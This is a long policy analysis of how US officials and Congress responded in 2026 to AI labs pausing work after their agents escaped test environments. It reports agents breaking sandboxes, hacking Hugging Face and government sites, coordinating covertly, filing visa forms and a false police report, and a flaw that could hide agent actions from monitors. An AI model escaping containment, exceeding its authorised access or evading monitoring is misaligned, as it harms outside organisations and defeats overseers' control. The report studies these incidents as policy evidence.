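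The 2014 pause was acceptable partly because it was narrow. It affected only about twenty projects at first, and officials exempted some they considered important for public health. The government paid for the work, so it could stop much of it by withholding money. It also announced a process for deciding what to do next, which included an outside study of risks and benefits and advice from a federal biosecurity board. In December 2017, the health department lifted the pause and adopted a system for reviewing proposed experiments individually. Critics complained that the reviews were secret and covered too few projects, and the dispute resurfaced after the Covid-19 pandemic. Trump's 2025 suspension also relied on the government's power over funding.

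A lab planning an AI pause could copy the 2014 pause's narrow scope, exemptions and promised review. For example, it could withhold a model's biological abilities while government scientists test them, and keep offering the rest. But a funding ban like the one in 2014 would barely affect a frontier lab, because investors and customers pay for most of its training. To pause its work, officials would need the lab's agreement, a new law or another legal tool such as the export order of June 2026. Stopping a general-purpose model for biological reasons would also be much more disruptive than the 2014 pause, because it would interrupt all the model's other uses.

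## How did US security officials respond to escaped agents and calls for a slowdown?

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times after their AI agents acted outside the tests they were taking. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This period is the closest there has been to a direct test of the backlash thesis, because leading labs did pause work, often over loss of control, and the president had promised to win the AI race. It is a limited test because most of the pauses lasted days or weeks and some covered only part of a company's work.

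### The incidents

In the largest incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

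OpenAI's agents were also active on American government websites that summer. One agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site for information from its civil rights office, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Another used login details it had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. Others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, on an online forum. OpenAI said none of this was a breach, but its agents had breached an Australian government health website in June.

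The American agencies responded calmly. The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, the Commerce Department pointed out that the Census data was public, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. None of them discussed what such agents might do next. Former officials had been more worried, and had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

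### What the labs stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work at least six times from August to October, and Anthropic also imposed one narrower restriction. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reuters, Axios and the companies' posts provided the details of the August pauses. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

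| Date (2026) | Company and work stopped | Kind of pause | Length | Known reaction from security officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet tighter controls | Internal use | Not announced | None |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Training | Two weeks | None |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Training | Start of the hold unclear | None |
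| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Training and testing | Several weeks | None |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models | Training and internal use | 11 days | None |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No new date known | None |
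| October | Anthropic: live internet access in all internal evaluations | Restriction on testing | Until its safeguards prove reliable | Demand for corrective action from the Super Intelligence Force |

No defence, intelligence or cyber agency is known to have praised or criticised any of the six pauses, moved a contract because of one, or favoured a rival in response. The lack of a known reaction doesn't show whether agencies welcomed the pauses, because they may have approved, not cared, known too little about them to react, or complained in private.

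### OpenAI's eleven days

The September pause was the broadest and is slightly better evidence than silence alone. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government websites, which OpenAI confirmed on the day the pause became public. But OpenAI said the discovery of the September escape triggered it.

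OpenAI used the pause to rebuild its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments and setting the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. The attacking agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to hold them), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

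One of the flaws affected many people outside OpenAI because it was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). CISA is responsible for defending networks against flaws like this, so it had an obvious reason to welcome the pause. No agency is known to have credited the pause for the fix.

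Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

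OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but seems not to have announced it until 23 October, so for about four weeks anyone relying on public statements would have thought that one of America's leading labs was still paused. Officials talked about AI a great deal in those weeks. Trump signed an accord with OpenAI and five other companies on 29 September, nine days into the pause, and named Jay Clayton to lead the new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. If officials had been angry with OpenAI for stopping, they would have had plenty of chances to say so.

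Officials seem to have tolerated the pause rather than welcomed it. But eleven days is a short time, and the company already had Astra on the market. Officials might have reacted differently if they had expected the pause to last six months.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more irritating to the Pentagon. In the June memorandum, the White House gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors. It wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. The 120 days ended on 3 October, just after OpenAI had shelved the model. But the public could not use GPT-6.1 Astra either, so OpenAI's decision did not widen that gap.

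### Replies to calls for a national slowdown

Officials were far less restrained when people asked the whole industry to slow down. The argument for a slowdown became prominent in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several researchers backed him, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk.

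Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, rejected Coxon's warning on 10 September. He told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about lost jobs and the destruction of humanity, and that Coxon had gathered people's fears of change into "one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harm. Michael was responding to a general prediction, as John Sherman had in 2023. Coxon had given him no test result to assess.

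Two days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei's proposal differs from a pause because work would continue across the industry at a slower pace.

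President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. He saw AI leadership as part of the contest with China and wanted as little regulation as possible, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He and his allies called the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving. Trump also described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy", MeriTalk reports. After the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

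The Pentagon's clearest statement came on 23 September, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States for talks. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital intelligence officer, acknowledged that all technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The phrase implies that AI is a weapon the country would give up while its enemy kept one. This is almost exactly the judgement the backlash thesis attributes to security officials.

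Stanley's remark is weaker evidence about how officials treat a lab that pauses. OpenAI was three days into its pause when he spoke, but the public did not learn of it until two days later, and he named no company. He praised the department's "great relationship with our frontier labs" and said that up to two million people a week were using its AI platform, GenAI.mil, compared with about 80,000 AI users in the department before. A department that depends so heavily on commercial models has a strong interest in getting better ones and in staying on good terms with the companies that make them.

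The word "unilateral" also leaves room for a slowdown that China joined, although Stanley did not suggest one. Axios reported that after the summit, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology. Neither side announced a limit on training or release. Officials who feared China were talking to Beijing about sharing information, not about the matching stop discussed in the first section.

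Clayton rejected a pause on 30 September, five days after OpenAI's became public. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI, was a national-security issue. He said other countries would keep developing it and no American should think that backing away was "a good strategy". He was discussing what the country should do, and neither that report nor Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* records him criticising OpenAI for stopping.

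Clayton preferred to promote the technology and its safety at the same time, as the government had done with aviation. He thought existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with many of the harms. The aviation comparison also works against his position, because regulators sometimes ground a type of aircraft after a crash. By the same reasoning, an official could support withdrawing an unsafe AI model while the industry kept growing.

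David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told AI labs they were free to slow down on their own, writing that executives who wanted to do so should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR reports that he backed the idea of a slowdown, but the remark can also be read as a taunt, daring the executives to accept the consequences of their own advice. Sacks is a prominent figure close to the president, but he is a venture capitalist who co-chairs a council of science advisers and does not speak for the security agencies.

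| Speaker and date | What prompted the remark | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, 10 September | Coxon's warning of extinction | Dismissed it as a "doom loop" |
| Trump, September | Calls to slow the whole industry | Refused, citing China |
| Stanley, 23 September | Debate about a national slowdown | "Unilateral disarmament" |
| Clayton, 30 September | Calls to pause development of advanced AI | Not a good strategy while others continue |
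| Sacks, September | Executives' calls for a slowdown | Labs need no one's permission |

The first four statements are good evidence for one part of the backlash thesis, that senior officials think, and readily say, that slowing down gives ground to China. The thesis also predicts that officials will punish a company for stopping, but none of these statements contains such a threat.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

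Michael said on 10 September that the Pentagon had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and would finish by the end of the month. Anthropic, one of the pausing labs, had announced a pause in some training ten days earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the shift was a backlash.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before the August pause. Anthropic had asked for extra safeguards on military use of its models, the Pentagon refused, and talks collapsed early in the year. The department listed the company as a supply-chain risk in March. Michael still gave the same reason in September, saying that the military needed software it could use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal. He did not mention the pause. He said he was glad that Anthropic had repaired relations with other parts of the government after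 the June export order.

The episode still matters to a lab considering a pause because it shows that a threat to drop the lab for pausing would be credible, particularly if the pause affected models already in military use. Within about six months of the March listing, the Pentagon had replaced most of what a leading company did for it on classified networks. Anthropic challenged the listing in two courts. By September a judge in California had ruled for the company, but the federal appeals court in Washington had not yet decided.

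In a late October filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could lead particular government bodies to single it out. It listed investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and visa action against its staff as possible consequences, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

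Companies list every plausible danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that the filing doesn't show the administration has taken any visa action against employees. The warning also concerned the company's political engagement. A lab that quietly stops a training run may face less risk than one that also campaigns for everyone else to stop.

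### Private testing

Officials publicly rejected a slowdown while the White House worked privately with the labs on safety. On 5 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Defense One reported that officials and companies were preparing secret safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico reported that officials planned to exempt cheaper models and focus on the best American products.

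AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's column *View* defended it, arguing that the testing mainly gives the government a head start in understanding new cyber abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would naturally keep this private. If the column is right, a test result that a safety researcher sees as a reason to stop might make an intelligence agency want to buy the model.

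The secrecy also makes the backlash thesis harder to judge, because the public might never learn whether officials had asked a lab to delay a model after a bad result or had complained about a lab's delay. The government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could have provided a more independent view, but its informal reporting to a White House office has raised doubts about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

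In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British government's AI testing institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of a Politico report. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute, which had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

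The September request resembles the June export order, though it was voluntary and much narrower. In both cases, security officials thought a model was dangerous enough to control who received it, and they gave the United States priority. They did not ask a lab to stop training in either case. The September request may have made the world's testing of new models less thorough, since the British institute is among the best-funded government testers.

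### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, create teams to run those controls and work with independent outside auditors. Each would also form an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and presented it as a way for the industry to police itself.

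The accord's reported terms do not require a company to stop training or withhold a model, or to say in advance what finding would make it do so. They also do not penalise a company for stopping, so a board committee that discovered a serious failure of control could recommend a pause without breaking any promise to the White House. This makes it slightly easier for a cautious lab to justify a pause, because it could say that its internal controls had worked as the president asked.

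### The Super Intelligence Force and the visa forms

Trump's task force dealt with its first case before it had formally met. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Separately, Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. The visa incident had prompted the task force's first "action" by 13 October, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

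The Force's leaders responded much more sharply than the agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had probed. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, they called prompt notification and repair a critical national-security duty and told Anthropic to be fully open with the people affected and the public, and to make amends. They told all AI companies that slow notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but their statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

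The task force came nearer than any other security body to responding to a lab's handling of an escaped agent, and its leaders criticised Anthropic for doing too little. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cyber evaluations. It now extended the measure to all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). The task force noted that the activity had stopped. A company that suspended the tests responsible for an incident would have taken the kind of decisive action the task force demanded.

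The harm was trivial, so the leaders were probably reacting to the delay and to the target, a government system. They may also have wanted to establish the new body's authority. Whatever their motives, they treated an AI system acting outside its instructions as a matter of national security without mentioning China, and they asked an American lab to be more cautious.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day period for its report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Besides the chairman, the Force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent was one of the officials who pressed Anthropic over Fable 5 in June.

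The members decided to have the president's science advisers write a study of AI's dangers under three headings: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third heading puts loss of control on the government's official list of dangers, beside two that security agencies already understood. Stan reports, citing Bloomberg, that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

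Michael, a vice chair, will build the system through which labs give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He dismissed Coxon's warning and led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Labs might be more reluctant to report alarming findings to an official who has already cut ties with one supplier. The system could still help a lab that pauses, because officials who have received the evidence early are less likely to suspect that the pause is a marketing exercise.

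### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own in a memorandum of 13 October, and announced it on 5 November. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review (2026) lists six functions:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- preventing separate investigations from getting in each other's way;
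- recommending enforcement priorities that protect the public and prevent misuse;
- acting as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
- absorbing the AI task force that the department announced in January and coordinating its civil lawsuits;
- writing guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advising on laws that promote innovation without burdensome regulation.

The memorandum is about people who misuse AI, such as foreign governments, criminal organisations and companies engaged in fraud. It also says that America's lead in the field must be "safeguarded against compromise". An agent that breaks into a website without instructions doesn't easily fit the memorandum's focus, because there may be no person who intended the crime. Prosecutors could still pursue the company that ran the agent if the company acted unlawfully. The lawyers writing in National Law Review advised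 companies to improve how they escalate and document incidents, and said that the duty to notify the task force about cases could slow investigations.

The risk of prosecution might encourage a lab to pause after an incident, since a lab that knowingly kept running an out-of-control system would be harder to defend in court. The risk of prosecution might also discourage the lab from explaining the pause in detail.

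### How far officials accepted the danger

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association described Trump's June order and memorandum as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which the administration gave companies a fairly free hand. "Custodial" fits the memorandum well, because much of it concerns guarding valuable property. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) likewise describes two aims, getting AI into use faster and protecting models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

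The June memorandum mostly addresses outside threats. It defines AI security as the protection of AI systems from design to deployment, and its definition of AI incident response covers recovery from poor performance or lost data, whether caused by a malfunction or an enemy attack. Neither definition clearly covers an agent that works extremely well and breaks into someone else's network, although the memorandum's separate requirement that systems be "controllable" would apply if an agency were using the agent.

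By December officials had also come to accept that an American model could be a threat even when no foreign power had stolen or misused it. On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates for some of its promises. The companies said they would announce by the end of the year how they would check that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That wording describes what happened at Hugging Face and on the visa site.

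US security officials did not conclude that labs should pause. Clayton explained why to *The Wall Street Journal* in October, saying that coming second in the AI race would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would leave the country better able to deal with them (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). The argument is strongest for dangers that a better model can help defend against, such as software flaws. It is weaker when the danger is a lab's own model escaping its control, because training a more capable one could make the escape harder to stop.

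Officials also did not treat every alarming finding as urgent. At the December meeting, they and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA does not describe the evidence behind that judgement. A lab that paused over such a discovery would have had to persuade officials who had already said publicly that it was not urgent.

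The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. The Force's report is due about twelve days later.

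## How far does bipartisan concern in Congress go?

Congress funds the security agencies and writes the laws under which they can cut off a supplier, so a lab that lost official favour by pausing would probably turn to Congress for help. Members of both parties have warned about advanced AI, but people often confuse three positions: worrying about superintelligence without proposing anything, wanting the government to test or license frontier models while companies keep building them, and wanting companies to stop. Republicans and Democrats share the worry, and some in each party back testing, but the main bill for a pause came from an independent senator and a Democratic representative.

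### The China committee and the defence act

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, on why American AI must lead. The witnesses included Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that companies should not release advanced AI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the whole world could have to deal with an independent AI if any country lost control of its own. Republican members also raised superintelligence. The committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot approve bills.

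Six months later Congress wrote a version of this concern into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy. The act requires the Pentagon to run an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how AI will develop beyond today's systems, follow adversaries' progress, and plan how the department should adopt and control such AI. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027. A Senate bill in July 2025 had proposed a similar body with "Artificial General Intelligence" in its name (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 2604*, 2025).

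The act passed with votes from both parties and is based on military security. It prepares the Pentagon to use more powerful AI safely but does not require any company to stop building it. However, a lab with an alarming finding could take it to a body of senior defence officials who are legally required to consider such dangers.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who sits on the Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill to make testing of advanced AI systems compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear-weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up the programme. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the largest training runs have already passed,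 would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, so the threshold might fall behind as training becomes more efficient.

The department would test how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which covers weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of operators, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. It also covers loss of control, which the senators defined broadly enough to include a system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted would both qualify.

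The power to block a model is much narrower. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day, but one that took part could release its model whatever the tests found. It could also keep training the model and using it internally, because the ban applies only to giving outsiders access.

The tests are meant to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

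The testing could be more useful than the ban to a lab that had paused, because government scientists could confirm the finding that led it to pause. But much of the testing would be classified, so the public might still have to rely on the company's account.

Hawley and Blumenthal listed national security first among their reasons for the bill, followed by public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and jobs. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal stressed threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Giving many reasons makes it easier to find co-sponsors, but a senator who signs because of jobs may have no interest in a pause over a model that deceives its operators.

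Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, noted in its *Review* (2025) that the bill provided no new money and gave the department no direct regulatory power. The blog still expected the duty to supply information to grow into active regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, joined as a co-sponsor in March 2026. In *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), the blog wrote that her influence as a subcommittee chair might get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. The bill had not become law by December 2026 and will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

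### Testing bills and investigations in 2026

The parties agree most easily when testing is voluntary. In February, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican on the Intelligence Committee, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, revived a bill that would have the government's testing centre develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes the bill's aim as cementing American leadership in AI. Young and Cantwell were therefore presenting testing as a way to stay ahead in AI, which an official concerned mainly with China could support.

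Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further on 21 July with his Secure AI Development Act. The bill would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach the same day, but Warner's staff must have written the bill earlier, so the admission can't explain it.

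The breach did increase bipartisan pressure. In early September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Hawley opened a Senate probe of OpenAI over the breach the same month, Axios reports. Like the risk of prosecution, such an investigation might encourage a lab to pause, but it gives no assurance that Congress will protect a lab that loses a contract by pausing.

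Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer who has warned about superintelligence for years, also gave members a closed-door briefing. The briefing is weak evidence of support for any policy, because attending does not commit members to a vote.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which treats some failures as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, these include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control. The analyst, who is not a lawyer, thought that any model breaking out of its test environment would count, but that the government could act only on large events. Officials would thus learn of many findings that might justify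 a pause but would be unable to order one.

### The pause bill

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sides with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Neither sits on a defence or intelligence committee. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In March he had proposed halting data-centre construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026).

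The September bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause in developing advanced AI. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Associated Press, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Setting up a cabinet department takes a long time, so the pause could easily outlast all of the labs' voluntary pauses in 2026. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

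The two sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence, which affects what the ban would cover. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The announcement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

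Sanders and Casar gave several reasons that a security official would recognise. They cited agents that hack into computers and AI that creates new viruses, and compared the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also wanted the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop any other country from building superintelligence. That partly answers the objection that a pause would be unilateral disarmament, although the American pause would begin before any other country had agreed to stop. But the sponsors also attacked "AI oligarchs", and Casar accused President Trump of wanting to encourage superintelligence. Republicans who share the fear of losing control would have trouble supporting the rest of the sponsors' message.

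Senator Bernie Sanders gave the labs no credit for pausing. His office's 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if it became unsafe and said that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. By then OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic had suspended some of its own. Sanders could fairly object that these pauses were short and partial. Even so, a lab that pauses for a few weeks cannot count on a political reward from the senator who most wants a pause.

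Some critics on the left doubt the labs' motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money, not safety. It favoured using existing laws.

The Democratic leadership has not adopted Sanders's position. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). The legislation he called for could be anything from reporting rules to a pause.

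| Measure | Lead sponsors | Main ground | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Both parties | Military security | Law | Pentagon planning for advanced AI |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Security, jobs and civil liberties | In committee | Compulsory testing |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | American leadership | Introduced | Voluntary standards |
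| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | Security of frontier models | Introduced | Testing before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Safety incidents | Trahan is rewriting it | Incident reports and audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Loss of control and corporate power | Sanders plans to revive it | Pause, ban and licensing |

### The November 2026 elections

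Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The campaign was mainly about issues other than AI. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. AI did play a part, since more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the poll asked about the two together, so some of these voters may have objected to a local data centre and had no opinion on superintelligence.

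The new Democratic majority can pass a bill through the House on its own, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to find four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and at most 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, though he expected to make deals eventually.

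Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills in January, after a Congress that mostly promoted the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill in February that relied on voluntary standards. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, she now wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

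Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised comprehensive legislation that addresses AI's risks to "national security, workers, and consumers" and keeps America "at the forefront of innovation", according to a spokeswoman in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. His wording leaves room for strict testing but very little for a long national pause. In December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would bring back his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

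Democrats also disagree about who should write the legislation. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee on AI, but some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel to protect their jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, and that her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Those rules would address loss of control more directly, but losing the Republican co-author would make 60 votes harder to reach in the Senate.

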